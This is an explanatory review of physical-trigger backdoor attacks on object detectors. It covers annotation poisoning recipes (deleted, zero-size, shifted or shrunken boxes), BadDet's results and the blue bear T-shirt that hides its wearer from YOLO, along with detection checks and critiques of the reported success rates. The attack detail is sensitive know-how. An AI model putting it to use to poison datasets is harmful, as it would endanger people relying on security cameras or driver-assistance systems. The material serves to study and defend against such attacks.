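# Physical objects as backdoor triggers in object detectors: poisoned annotations and threat models

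## How an object detector learns, and how poisoned data plants a backdoor

An object detector finds the objects in an image and names them. Cars use detectors to spot pedestrians and road signs, security systems use them to watch for people, and hospitals use them on medical scans. Engineers train a detector, which is a neural network, on thousands of images in which people have drawn a bounding box around each object of interest and recorded its class. Each box and its class name together are called an annotation. As Dao, Le and colleagues point out in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024), training takes so much data that practitioners often use other people's datasets, gather images from the internet or outsource the collection.

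Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. On ordinary images, the detector works normally and passes its tests. A digital trigger is a pattern pasted into the image file. A physical trigger is a real object or arrangement of objects that the camera captures, such as a T-shirt, a sticker or a mug. To use a digital trigger, the attacker must alter images between the camera and the model, whereas a physical trigger only has to be in the scene. When the trigger is present, the detector may fail to report the triggered object (a disappearance attack), report it as a class the attacker chose (a misclassification attack), or report an object that is not there (a generation attack).

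### What a detector reports, and how engineers score it

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a class, a bounding box and a confidence score (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*). *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a box by the horizontal and vertical position of its top-left corner, its width and its height. The confidence score runs from 0 to 1, and the system ignores detections that score below a threshold the user sets.

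Intersection over union (IoU) is the standard measure of how closely two boxes match. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotated box around a mug is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector predicts a box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. A perfect match scores 1, and two boxes that do not touch score 0. A common rule accepts a detection if the class is right and the IoU is at least 0.5, so this one would pass if the detector also labeled it a mug.

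Most detectors first produce far more boxes than there are objects, with many boxes around the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping the box with the highest confidence, deleting other boxes whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeating this with the boxes that remain. NMS usually compares only boxes of the same class, so a stop sign detected as both "stop" and "speed limit" can keep both boxes.

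Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score on ordinary test images. For each class, the evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and works down the list. Suppose the test images contain three mugs and the detector reports four, which are right, wrong, right and right in order of confidence. At each correct detection, the evaluator calculates the fraction of detections so far that are correct, which gives 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. In the simplest version of the calculation, the average precision for mugs is the mean of these fractions, 0.81. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes, and papers often print it on a scale of 0 to 100. Even a high mAP cannot rule out a backdoor if the test images do not contain the trigger.

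### How annotations train the network, and why a missing box matters

During training, a loss function measures the difference between the network's predictions and the annotations, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce that difference. Detector designs differ in how they pair predictions with annotations.

Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. One network proposes regions that might contain an object of any kind, and a second network classifies each region and corrects its box. To train the first network, Ren and colleagues lay reference boxes ("anchors") over the image, nine at each of roughly 2,400 positions. An anchor counts as an object if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7 or is higher than any other anchor's IoU with that box. It counts as background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Anchors in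 between do not contribute to training. The misplaced mug box, with an IoU of 0.67, would normally be one of these.

YOLO is a fast one-stage detector that uses a single network to predict boxes and classes in one pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original version, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. The target for the confidence score is the IoU between the predicted and annotated boxes in that cell, and zero in cells with no annotated object.

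The third family uses transformers, a type of network that first became popular for language. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first of these detectors, DETR. It makes a fixed number of predictions. Training matches each annotated object to exactly one prediction and teaches the model to label the rest "no object". This matching discourages duplicates, so DETR doesn't need NMS. DINO, which appears in several later experiments, builds on DETR. Some recent one-stage detectors, including YOLOv10 and the model described in *YOLO26* (2026), have also dropped NMS.

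All three designs treat an unannotated object as background. Deleting the mug's box makes Faster R-CNN count the anchors on the mug as background, unless another annotated box covers the same spot. In YOLO, the target confidence for the mug's cell drops to zero, and DETR's training pushes the prediction that would have matched the mug towards "no object". The image then trains the network to ignore the mug. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, trace the effect to the standard loss, which assumes that every unlabelled region is background. Missing labels also cause this problem without an attack. In the insect-nest images of *Efficient Brood Cell Detection in Layer Trap Nests for Bees and Wasps* (2026), some brood cells of common species have no labels, and YOLO's loss penalises correct detections of them as false positives.

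An attacker who wants an object to disappear can exploit this directly. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) describes a disappearance attack as a misclassification attack whose target class is the background. Some detectors have an explicit background class, while others treat a box as background when its scores for all the real classes are low.

Missing boxes are common, though, and by themselves they do surprisingly little damage. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) removed 30% of the annotations from PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark, and trained Faster R-CNN on the rest. Its mAP fell only from 81.3 to 76.8, and with half the annotations gone it was still 69.1. They argue that the detector gave objects lower scores overall but still ranked them above true background, and mAP depends on the ranking. They also put the share of unannotated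 objects in COCO, the benchmark used in many later experiments, at 17%.

This tolerance for missing boxes does not extend to an attack, because the attacker's omissions follow a pattern. If boxes are missing only from people in a particular T-shirt, the shirt predicts the omission, and the network can learn to treat people wearing it as background while still detecting other people. Nothing in the image predicts random omissions, so the network can do little better than lower its scores somewhat for all objects. Ordinary gaps in a dataset also make the attack harder to notice, since one more missing box is unlikely to look suspicious.

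The type of detector probably affects how easily this works. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes two-stage detectors as more robust to missing labels than one-stage ones. That fits the results in *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022), where poisoned data alone could hide people from YOLO, but hiding them from Faster R-CNN required interfering with the training procedure.

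### From poisoned data to a backdoor

The idea of a backdoored neural network goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. The basic recipe is to mix poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer, into a larger body of clean ones. Training then minimises a single sum:

total loss = loss on clean images (against the true annotations) + loss on poisoned images (against the attacker's annotations)

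The training procedure does not distinguish between the two terms, and training a large network can usually make both small. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one performing the intended task and the other detecting only the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a second network to an architecture the customer has specified, but training on poisoned data can find weights that make the single network behave like the pair.

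Their main test already used an object detector, Faster R-CNN, which they trained on 8,612 images of US traffic signs sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a trigger the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a flower) into some of the images and changed the class of triggered stop signs to "speed limit". The resulting models misread between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three triggers, close to the 90.0% of a model trained on clean data. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell in all three models, from 88.3% to 76.3% in the worst case, which a careful buyer might have caught by checking each class separately.

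Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph showed that a physical trigger could work, but not how often it would.

Two figures describe most later experiments. One is the poison rate, the share of training images that the attacker has altered or supplied. Papers count it differently. Dao and colleagues give it as a percentage of the images in the target class, so in a dataset with ten classes of equal size, their 5% is 0.5% of the whole. Other papers count objects instead of images.

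The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered objects or video frames in which the intended error occurs. ASR can overstate how well a misclassification attack works. Dunnett and colleagues observe that a detector may report both the attacker's class and the true class for the same object, which ASR counts as a success. They therefore add the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects whose correct class the detector still reports.

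### Triggers and adversarial patches

A backdoor trigger differs from an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern that makes an unmodified model fail. The attacker makes a patch by using a computer to adjust the pattern until a trained detector's scores drop. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) describes patches that hid people from YOLO when printed and held up to a camera. They transferred poorly to a very different architecture such as Faster R-CNN. Because optimisation determines the pattern, it tends to look odd. Ma and colleagues note that movement, distance and viewing angle can all weaken the patch.

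A backdoor attacker tampers with the victim's data or training before the model goes into service, so that the model learns to respond to a trigger the attacker chose. The trigger can be an ordinary shop-bought object, and the attacker has nothing to compute when using it. Ma and colleagues compared published patch results with their own T-shirt backdoor. The patches hid people from YOLO-V2 between 17% and 64% of the time, while the T-shirt averaged 90% or more indoors and 99% outdoors against YOLO-V3 and YOLO-V4. The models and footage differed, so this comparison is only rough. The backdoor also requires access to the victim's data or training, which a patch attacker doesn't need.

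### Five kinds of access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Slides on it by Vassilev list four attacker capabilities: control over the training set, control over the model, control over source code, and the ability to query the model. For poisoned detectors it is worth dividing control over the training set further, because an inspector would have to look for the damage in different places. The experiments assume one or more of these kinds of access:

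- Annotations only: the attacker changes boxes or class names and leaves every image untouched. This is annotation-only poisoning.
- Images only: the attacker alters or supplies images, and somebody honest annotates them. Dao and colleagues tested a version of this on classifiers by adding faint distortions to correctly labelled photographs in which no trigger appeared. With a tenth of the target person's photographs altered, their strongest attack made a face recogniser misidentify 98% to 100% of test images of the chosen person in sunglasses. With a tennis ball as the trigger for misreading cats, the rate was only 10% to 36%.
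- Images with annotations: the attacker contributes finished training examples. The annotations may be false, or they may look correct to a person who inspects the image, which makes it clean-annotation poisoning.
- Training control: the attacker can change the training procedure as well as the data. Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who outsources training and checks only the accuracy of the model that comes back.
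- Supply of pretrained weights: the attacker publishes a trained model, and the victim downloads it and trains it further on clean data. The backdoor has to survive that retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US sign model on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present, so the effect had weakened but not gone.

### Real objects as triggers: the face-recognition study

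*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020; presented at a conference in 2021) was the first large test of physical triggers, and it used faces. The researchers photographed ten volunteers with and without seven cheap accessories: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 photographs, 2,670 showed a trigger. The researchers assumed an attacker who could add mislabelled photographs to the training set but had no control over training itself.

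With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the seven objects reached an ASR of at least 98% on VGG16, a common network, while earrings reached only 69%. Results on two other networks were mostly similar, although white tape reached only 81% on one of them. Earrings did worse because the networks relied on the centre of the face, so a trigger at the edge had little influence. When the researchers digitally moved the earring onto the face, its ASR rose to 99%, and moving the sunglasses off the face cut theirs from 99% to 81%.

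The attacker in these tests needed a large share of the training set, between 15% and 25%. Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who could contribute photographs of only 10 of the 75 people. Attacks using sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded more than 95% of the time, while the success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape. They also found that the attacker didn't need to photograph people wearing the triggers, because models trained on images with digitally pasted sunglasses or bandanas responded to real ones. Digitally pasted triggers have been less reliable for road signs.

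Four defences designed for digital triggers did badly. One of them, Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers among the training examples, caught only about 40% of the poisoned photographs, and retraining without those photographs lowered the ASR by less than two percentage points. Wenger and colleagues attribute the failures to the triggers being ordinary objects, since sunglasses activate many of the same neurons as a clean face does. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a later method that named the trigger in a compromised network within five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for brute-force search.

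Face recognition is in some respects easier to attack than object detection. The network receives one face that fills most of the picture and returns one name. A detector must handle objects of any size at any position, and the trigger may cover only a few pixels of the frame. Ma and colleagues point out that hiding an object is harder still, because the detector proposes many boxes for it and the attack must suppress them all.

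## BadDet and the basic ways to falsify an annotation

In the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the attacker changed the annotations only by swapping class names. Someone who controls annotations can also add, delete or move boxes. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) used several of these options to define four attacks: object generation, regional misclassification, global misclassification and object disappearance. Dunnett and colleagues call *BadDet* the seminal work on backdoors in object detection. *ODPure* (2026), a recent paper on removing backdoors, still uses the categories of generation, misclassification and disappearance.

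The attacker in BadDet alters some of the images and annotations in a clean dataset and publishes the result online. The victim downloads it and trains a detector in the normal way, so the attacker does not control the training. Chan and colleagues describe the altered portion as small, but in their main experiments it was 10% to 30% of the images.

### Four falsifications of one image

Suppose a training image, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, shows a person and a stop sign. An honest annotator lists the class of each object, followed by the left edge, top edge, width and height of its box:

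- person: 100, 150, 80, 240
- stop sign: 400, 100, 60, 60

In BadDet's main experiments the digital trigger is a small chessboard pattern, and the attacker's chosen class is "person". Applied to this image, the four attacks look like this:

| Attack | Change to the image | Annotations afterwards | What the trained detector does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | One trigger at a random place, here centred on (305, 405) | person: 100, 150, 80, 240<br>stop sign: 400, 100, 60, 60<br>person: 290, 375, 30, 60 | Reports a person where the trigger is |
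| Regional misclassification | A trigger on the top-left corner of the stop sign's box | person: 100, 150, 80, 240<br>person: 400, 100, 60, 60 | Reports the triggered sign as a person |
| Global misclassification | One trigger in the top-left corner of the whole image | person: 100, 150, 80, 240<br>person: 400, 100, 60, 60 | Reports every object in the image as a person |
| Object disappearance | A trigger on the top-left corner of the person's box | stop sign: 400, 100, 60, 60 | Does not report the person |

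The two misclassification attacks produce identical annotations and differ only in the position of the trigger. In the regional attack, each object that the detector should misclassify carries its own trigger, so an image with five cars would get five triggers. In the global attack, one trigger changes the class of every object in the image. The disappearance attack also uses one trigger per object, so if an image showed three people, the attacker would put a trigger on each and delete all three boxes.

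### BadDet's results

Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on poisoned versions of PASCAL VOC and COCO. They counted a detection only if its confidence and its IoU were both above 0.5. The ASRs were:

| Attack | Poison rate | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 10% | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
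| Global misclassification | 30% | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Object disappearance | 20% | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

On clean images, the backdoored detectors lost less than 10% of their accuracy.

Generation was the most effective attack even though it used the fewest poisoned images, probably because the detector only has to learn what the trigger looks like. The invented people had an average confidence above 0.95. Disappearance is harder because the trigger has to cancel the features of a person who is still visible. A pasted patch might also hide someone by covering them, so Chan and colleagues tested clean detectors on images with the same patches, and fewer than 5% of the people stopped being detected. In the backdoored detectors, the trigger lowered the average confidence of the boxes that disappeared from above 0.75 to below 0.22.

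The disappearance attack also needs many examples of the class it hides. When Chan and colleagues tried to hide sheep, which are much rarer than people in VOC, they could poison only 1% of the images, and the ASR fell to 37.2%. Generating false sheep still worked 98.7% of the time.

Global misclassification worked less well than its ASR suggests. On VOC, Faster R-CNN labelled 61.5% of the other objects as people when the trigger was present. Yet its mAP, scored against the true annotations, fell only from 66.4 on clean images to 57.3 on those triggered images. The score should have fallen much further if the detector had stopped reporting the true classes of most objects, so it was probably reporting many objects twice, once as a person and once correctly. The regional attack on the same detector and dataset cut mAP from 67.2 to 29.1, so it suppressed many more of the true classes, although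 Dunnett and colleagues later found frequent double labels with that attack too.

To test whether the backdoors survive retraining, Chan and colleagues poisoned detectors on COCO and trained them further on clean VOC images. The generation attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time, and the disappearance attack succeeded 63.0% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 50.9% on YOLOv3. The two misclassification attacks dropped to between 14% and 18%. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the datasets' class definitions. For example, VOC's "tv" class includes computer monitors, but COCO's does not. After retraining, the trigger caused detectors to classify 38% of cars, but only 5% of televisions, as people.

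### Boxes with zero width and height

BadDet's disappearance attack hides one chosen class. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*, set out to hide any object that carried the trigger. They picked objects of all classes at random, pasted a white patch on the centre of each, and set the width and height of its box to zero. The class and the centre of the box stayed the same. In the example, the person's annotation would become:

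- person: 140, 270, 0, 0

The entry is still in the file, but its box has shrunk to a point in the middle of the person's body.

Luo and colleagues gave a poison rate of 5%. As Dunnett and colleagues point out, this is a share of objects, so it is not comparable with BadDet's 20% of images. The test was on COCO, with a trigger on every object in the test images:

| Detector | Clean images: normal model | Clean images: backdoored model | Triggered images: normal model | Triggered images: backdoored model |
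|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 36.9 | 35.2 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 13.5 |

All the figures are mean average precision (mAP). The backdoored detectors performed almost normally on clean images and very badly on triggered ones. The patches had little effect on detectors without a backdoor. Three other patch designs worked about as well as the white one.

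However, a low mAP does not prove that the objects disappeared, because the score also falls if a detector reports an object twice, draws its box in the wrong place or gets its class wrong. When Dunnett and colleagues examined this attack, they often saw duplicate detections and "phantom" boxes near the triggered objects. They think the zero-size annotations caused these, which is plausible because such an annotation still marks a point as the location of an object of a certain class. The ASR would have been a better measure, because it checks each triggered object separately.

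Luo and colleagues also printed their patch, stuck it on real objects, including a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them with an iPhone. Sparse R-CNN missed the objects with the patch and detected others. The paper includes example frames but no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that a printed trigger can work.

### Boxes in the wrong place

In a mislocalisation attack, the detector reports the right class but puts the box in the wrong place. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, a collection of clean and backdoored detectors for testing detection methods, includes this as one of four types of attack, alongside misclassification, disappearance and generation. The trigger moves a box up, down, left or right by the box's own size. If it moved the example person's box to the right, the annotation would be:

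- person: 180, 150, 80, 240

The new box starts where the old one ended, so their IoU is zero. A detector that learned this shift would draw the box next to the person instead of around them. A robot or car using that output might steer around the wrong spot.

In *Phantom*, Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026) produced the same kind of error with a different falsification. They kept the correct box and added a second, overlapping box of the same class, shifted to the right. They also altered the training procedure, so this version requires training control. Across four recent versions of YOLO, they reported mislocalisation ASRs of 78.5% to 83.1% on COCO and 92.8% to 94.8% on VOC.

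The box can also stay where it is and change size. Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *ShrinkBox*, aimed this at driver-assistance systems that estimate distance from a single camera. The further away a car is, the smaller its box, so some of these systems treat distance as roughly inversely proportional to the height of the box. If a box is a fifth too short, a car 20 metres away appears to be 25 metres away, and the collision warning may come late. Shrinking the example person's box by a fifth in each direction gives:

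- person: 108, 174, 64, 192

The IoU between this box and the true one is 0.64. Under the common 0.5 threshold, a prediction that matches the smaller box still counts as correct. An evaluator would need a stricter threshold, such as 0.75, to see the error.

Shahzad and colleagues shrank the boxes of cars in KITTI, a driving dataset, enough to make each car seem 5 metres further away. The trigger was a picture of a Pokéball pasted on the car. With a poison rate of 4%, again counted in objects, they reported an ASR of 96.4% on YOLOv9m. The average error of a distance estimator that used the detector's boxes rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres on triggered cars.

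That ASR probably overstates the attack's success. Its denominator includes only detections whose IoU with the shrunken box was at least 0.6. For cars closer than about 17 metres, the shrunken box is so much smaller than the true one that a correct, full-size detection would fall below this threshold. The ASR therefore excludes many of the attack's failures on nearby cars. The increase in distance error is better evidence of harm.

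### What a reviewer or an automatic check could notice

Shahzad and colleagues argue that a quick scan of the dataset would expose all four BadDet attacks. Luo and colleagues argue that missing boxes would escape notice, because honest annotators often overlook objects. Who is right depends on how common each kind of error is in ordinary data.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured annotation errors in four standard datasets by having crowdworkers annotate them again. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on whose class the workers largely agreed, they found 7.3 missing boxes, 9.5 badly placed boxes and 0.3 wrong classes per 100 original annotations in COCO. Wrong classes were also the rarest error in VOC, KITTI and the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, at 0.1 to 1.2 per 100. When they included small and ambiguous objects,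 missing boxes in COCO rose to 44 per 100.

These figures support Shahzad and colleagues on misclassification and Luo and colleagues on disappearance. The falsifications would leave different signs:

- **Generation:** A reviewer who sees the boxes drawn on the image would find a "person" on an empty patch of road. If every false box has the same size, as in BadDet's test images, a count of box sizes would show an odd spike.
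- **Misclassification:** A stop sign labelled "person" is obvious to anyone who looks at it, and honest errors of this kind are rare. The box is also square, which is unusual for a person. After global misclassification, every object in the image has the same class, so a script could flag crowded images with only one class.
- **Disappearance:** Since one missing box is unremarkable, the useful clue is whether the people without boxes have something in common, such as the same patch or garment.
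- **Zero-size boxes:** On screen, this looks the same as a missing box. In the annotation file it is the easiest falsification to catch, because a script only has to search for boxes with no width or height.
- **Mislocalisation:** A box that has moved by its full width stands out. A box that is a fifth too small looks like careless work, and badly placed boxes are common. The extra boxes in Huo and colleagues' version would show up in a search for overlapping boxes of the same class.

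Reviewers can rarely look at every image in a large dataset, so researchers have built automatic checks for accidental annotation errors. Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, simulated four kinds of random error: missing boxes, wrong classes, misplaced boxes and boxes on background. These correspond closely to disappearance, misclassification, mislocalisation and generation attacks, respectively.

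Schubert and colleagues look for annotation errors by running a trained two-stage detector on the dataset and calculating the loss for each object separately. If a person has no box, the detector's first stage still predicts an object there with high confidence, which raises the loss. A box on empty road causes a high loss in both stages, while a wrong class affects only the second. A misplaced box increases the part of the loss that measures position and size. Reviewers then check the objects with the highest losses. On the public dataset where the method performed best, 71.5% of the flagged cases they checked were real errors.

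Penquitt and colleagues got much worse results when they tested such methods against the real errors they had found. On COCO, the loss method found 31% of the errors, and only 14% of the cases it flagged were real errors. A simpler method took the objects that a detector reported but the annotations lacked, and ranked them by confidence. It found 51% of the errors, and 38% of its flags were correct.

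A backdoor also undermines these checks because they rely on errors being unpredictable. If the team trains the checking detector on the poisoned dataset, the detector may learn the backdoor. Its predictions would then match the false annotations whenever the trigger is present, so those annotations would have a low loss and the check would miss them. A detector trained on separate, trusted data would avoid this problem, but the check could still only find annotations that are actually wrong.

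### Pasted patches and real objects

Nearly all the results above come from digital triggers. BadDet's chessboard had a fixed size in pixels for each attack, such as 29 × 29 for disappearance, and Chan and colleagues blended it into the image at half strength, so the trigger looked almost identical in training and testing. A real sticker's appearance changes with distance, angle, light and motion blur. Chan and colleagues wrote that their attacks could generalise to the physical world but did not test a real object. They tried more familiar triggers, including a watermelon, but these were also pictures pasted into the file. The attacks' success rates are therefore poor evidence of how often a real object would fool a detector through a camera.

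## The T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector

BadDet left open whether a real object, seen through a camera, could hide a person from a detector. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) tested this with a blue T-shirt that had a cartoon bear on the front. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) added another type of detector and further tests in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*. They bought the shirts from Pinduoduo, a Chinese online shop, for about $3.50 each.

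They had also tried a hat, but chose a T-shirt because a guard might ask someone to take off a hat but would rarely ask them to take off a T-shirt. The wearer need not know about the attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could choose a company's uniform as the trigger, so that a self-driving car fails to detect the company's employees.

### How the training images single out one shirt

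Ma and colleagues filmed three volunteers, indoors and outdoors, in blue, black and yellow bear shirts. They split the videos into still images and drew a box around every person except the one in the blue shirt. This gave them 502 poisoned images, and they added 50 more taken in difficult conditions such as poor light or long distance. They mixed these with 14,041 ordinary images from PASCAL VOC. The paper gives the poison rate as about 3%, but the counts give 3.5% without the extra images and 3.8% with them.

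Training treats the person without a box as background. The black and yellow bear shirts help determine which features the detector learns to associate with the missing box. If every bear shirt in the training images had been blue, the detector could have lowered its loss by ignoring anyone with a bear on their chest, whatever the colour. But the people in black and yellow bear shirts do have boxes, so missing them raises the loss. Ignoring everyone in blue would also raise the loss, because VOC contains thousands of annotated people in everyday clothes, many of them presumably blue. Therefore, only the combination of blue and bear reliably predicts a missing box.

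The contrast examples also help keep the backdoor hidden, since a backdoor that responded to every blue shirt would soon show up in ordinary testing.

To check that the detector had learned the combination, Ma and colleagues filmed five students taking turns in the blue shirt while the others wore different colours. CenterNet, one of the detectors they tested, missed whoever wore the blue shirt. It still detected people in two colours that had not appeared in the poisoned images. Wearing the blue shirt back to front, with the bear facing the camera, also hid the wearer.

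Ma and colleagues then bought three blue shirts with different pictures. The detector missed the wearers in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. They attribute the 14.5% to the contrast examples in the training images, which showed the bear on other colours but no other pictures on the same blue shirt. This explanation is plausible, and it offers defenders a little hope, because a tester who tries clothes similar to the trigger might set off the backdoor without finding the exact shirt.

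### Results on video

The test set consisted of 19 videos, about 11,800 frames, shot on an iPhone 11. None of the people who wore the trigger in these videos appeared in the training images. In one video the wearer walks away from the camera, so only 18 test the attack. Ma and colleagues counted a frame as a success if the detector produced no box around the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5, so a badly misplaced box would also count as a disappearance.

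The table shows the average ASR for three one-stage detectors. CenterNet differs from the two YOLO versions in that it does not use anchors.

| Scene | Attack videos | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, small group | 3 | 1–2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor, partly backlit | 1 | up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera moving around the wearer | 1 | up to 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
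| Open ground outdoors | 5 | up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car park entrance, dark to bright | 3 | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Busy basketball court | 3 | 1–10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Indoor crowd, poor light | 2 | under 4 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. The mAP went from 86.2 to 86.1 for YOLOv3, from 85.2 to 86.3 for YOLOv4, and stayed at 76.5 for CenterNet. Checking each class separately might have exposed the backdoor in the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, but it would not have exposed this one, because average precision for people fell by at most half a point.

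The attack depends on the bear being visible to the camera. When the wearer walked away down the car park ramp, the detector missed them in only 5 of 661 frames. In two other videos the wearer's back is to the camera part of the time, and Ma and colleagues report that the detectors found the wearer then. Yet one of these videos has an ASR of 100% for both YOLOv3 and CenterNet, so the calculation must have left out the frames in which the bear was hidden. Someone crossing a monitored room in this shirt would probably be detected whenever their back was to the camera.

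Distance and poor light also caused failures, at least at first. Before Ma and colleagues added the 50 extra images, YOLOv3 had an average ASR of 85.9%, and only 58.2% on one video of the basketball court. Afterwards the average was 97.9%. Resolution is part of the problem, because the YOLO models shrink the longer side of each video frame from 1,920 pixels to 416. A logo 40 pixels wide in the video is therefore less than 9 pixels wide when it reaches the network.

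With the extra images, the ASR on that basketball video rose to 100%. Fifty images are only about 0.3% of the training set, so an attacker can fix such weaknesses with little extra data. However, the extra images covered the same conditions in which the first model had struggled, so if Ma and colleagues chose them after seeing the test results, the final figures somewhat overstate the attack's success.

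### How much the videos prove

The number of frames makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each main video lasts 6 to 22 seconds at 60 frames per second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the test is closer to 18 trials than to 11,800. Even if the detector had missed the wearer throughout all 18 videos, a 95% confidence interval for the attack's failure rate on similar videos would still extend to about 15%. The trials also share one shirt design, one phone and a small group of volunteers. The paper offers only a demonstration video for the hat.

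A detector can also catch the wearer despite a high ASR per frame. In the first indoor video, which lasts about eight seconds, YOLOv3 had an ASR of 88.6%, so it still detected the wearer in roughly 55 frames. An alarm that needs only one detection would have gone off.

None of the tests went beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds, so they are more relevant to a security camera above a door than to a self-driving car. If the detector can still find the wearer at 30 metres, where the bear may be too small to recognise, the car might have time to brake.

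*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports much weaker results with a different T-shirt, which had a picture of a face printed on it. The team trained YOLOv5 on images with the face pasted in digitally, then tested it on nine videos of the shirt filmed in a corridor and on a rooftop. The detector with a basic version of the backdoor missed the wearer in 3% to 22% of frames, compared with 1% to 5% for a clean detector. When the team also changed the training procedure to make the backdoor more robust, the detector missed the wearer in 36% to 78% of frames.

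They could not run the bear-shirt attack for comparison because they did not have its training images. The detectors, shirts and scenes all differed, but the training images are a likely reason for the gap, because the bear-shirt detectors learned from images of a real shirt, with folds, shadows and blur.

Qian and colleagues also measured distance and angle separately, using computer-generated people in a 3D scene. Their more robust backdoor worked in 100% of images at 2 metres, 83% at 7 metres and 79% at 12 metres. Angle had a larger effect. The ASR fell from 100% when the person faced the camera to 75% at 30 degrees and 29% at 60 degrees. Each figure is a multiple of 1/24, so the tests probably used few images. The results still suggest that mounting the camera to one side would weaken such an attack considerably.

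### Why the same images failed against Faster R-CNN

When Ma and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on the same poisoned data, the average ASR was only 14.3%. That figure comes mostly from two videos of the car park entrance, with ASRs of 89% and 81%. The other 14 videos averaged 4.2%, including a third video of the same entrance at 5%. The paper does not explain the two exceptions.

Ma and colleagues attribute the resistance to how Faster R-CNN trains its first stage, the network that proposes regions. This stage has more than 20,000 anchors per image but learns from a random sample of only 256. Suppose 20 out of 21,600 anchors fit the wearer closely. Even if the sample consisted entirely of background anchors, about four samples in five would include none of those 20, so the first stage would usually learn nothing about the shirt from the missing box. YOLO has no such sampling step, so the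 missing box affects its training every time it processes the image.

Research on accidental omissions supports this account. *Faster ILOD* (2020), a paper on adding new classes to an existing detector, found that the proposal network was fairly robust to missing annotations, and gave the same reason. But the second stage should be more vulnerable. Wu and colleagues point out that it processes far fewer regions and these contain a large share of the objects, so missing boxes significantly affect its training. Ma and colleagues did not test the two stages separately, and random sampling in the first stage is probably only part of the explanation.

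Faster R-CNN is not always resistant to deleted boxes. BadDet's disappearance attack, which used a digital trigger and a much higher poison rate, worked better on it than on YOLOv3. More poisoned images or a more uniform trigger may therefore overcome the resistance.

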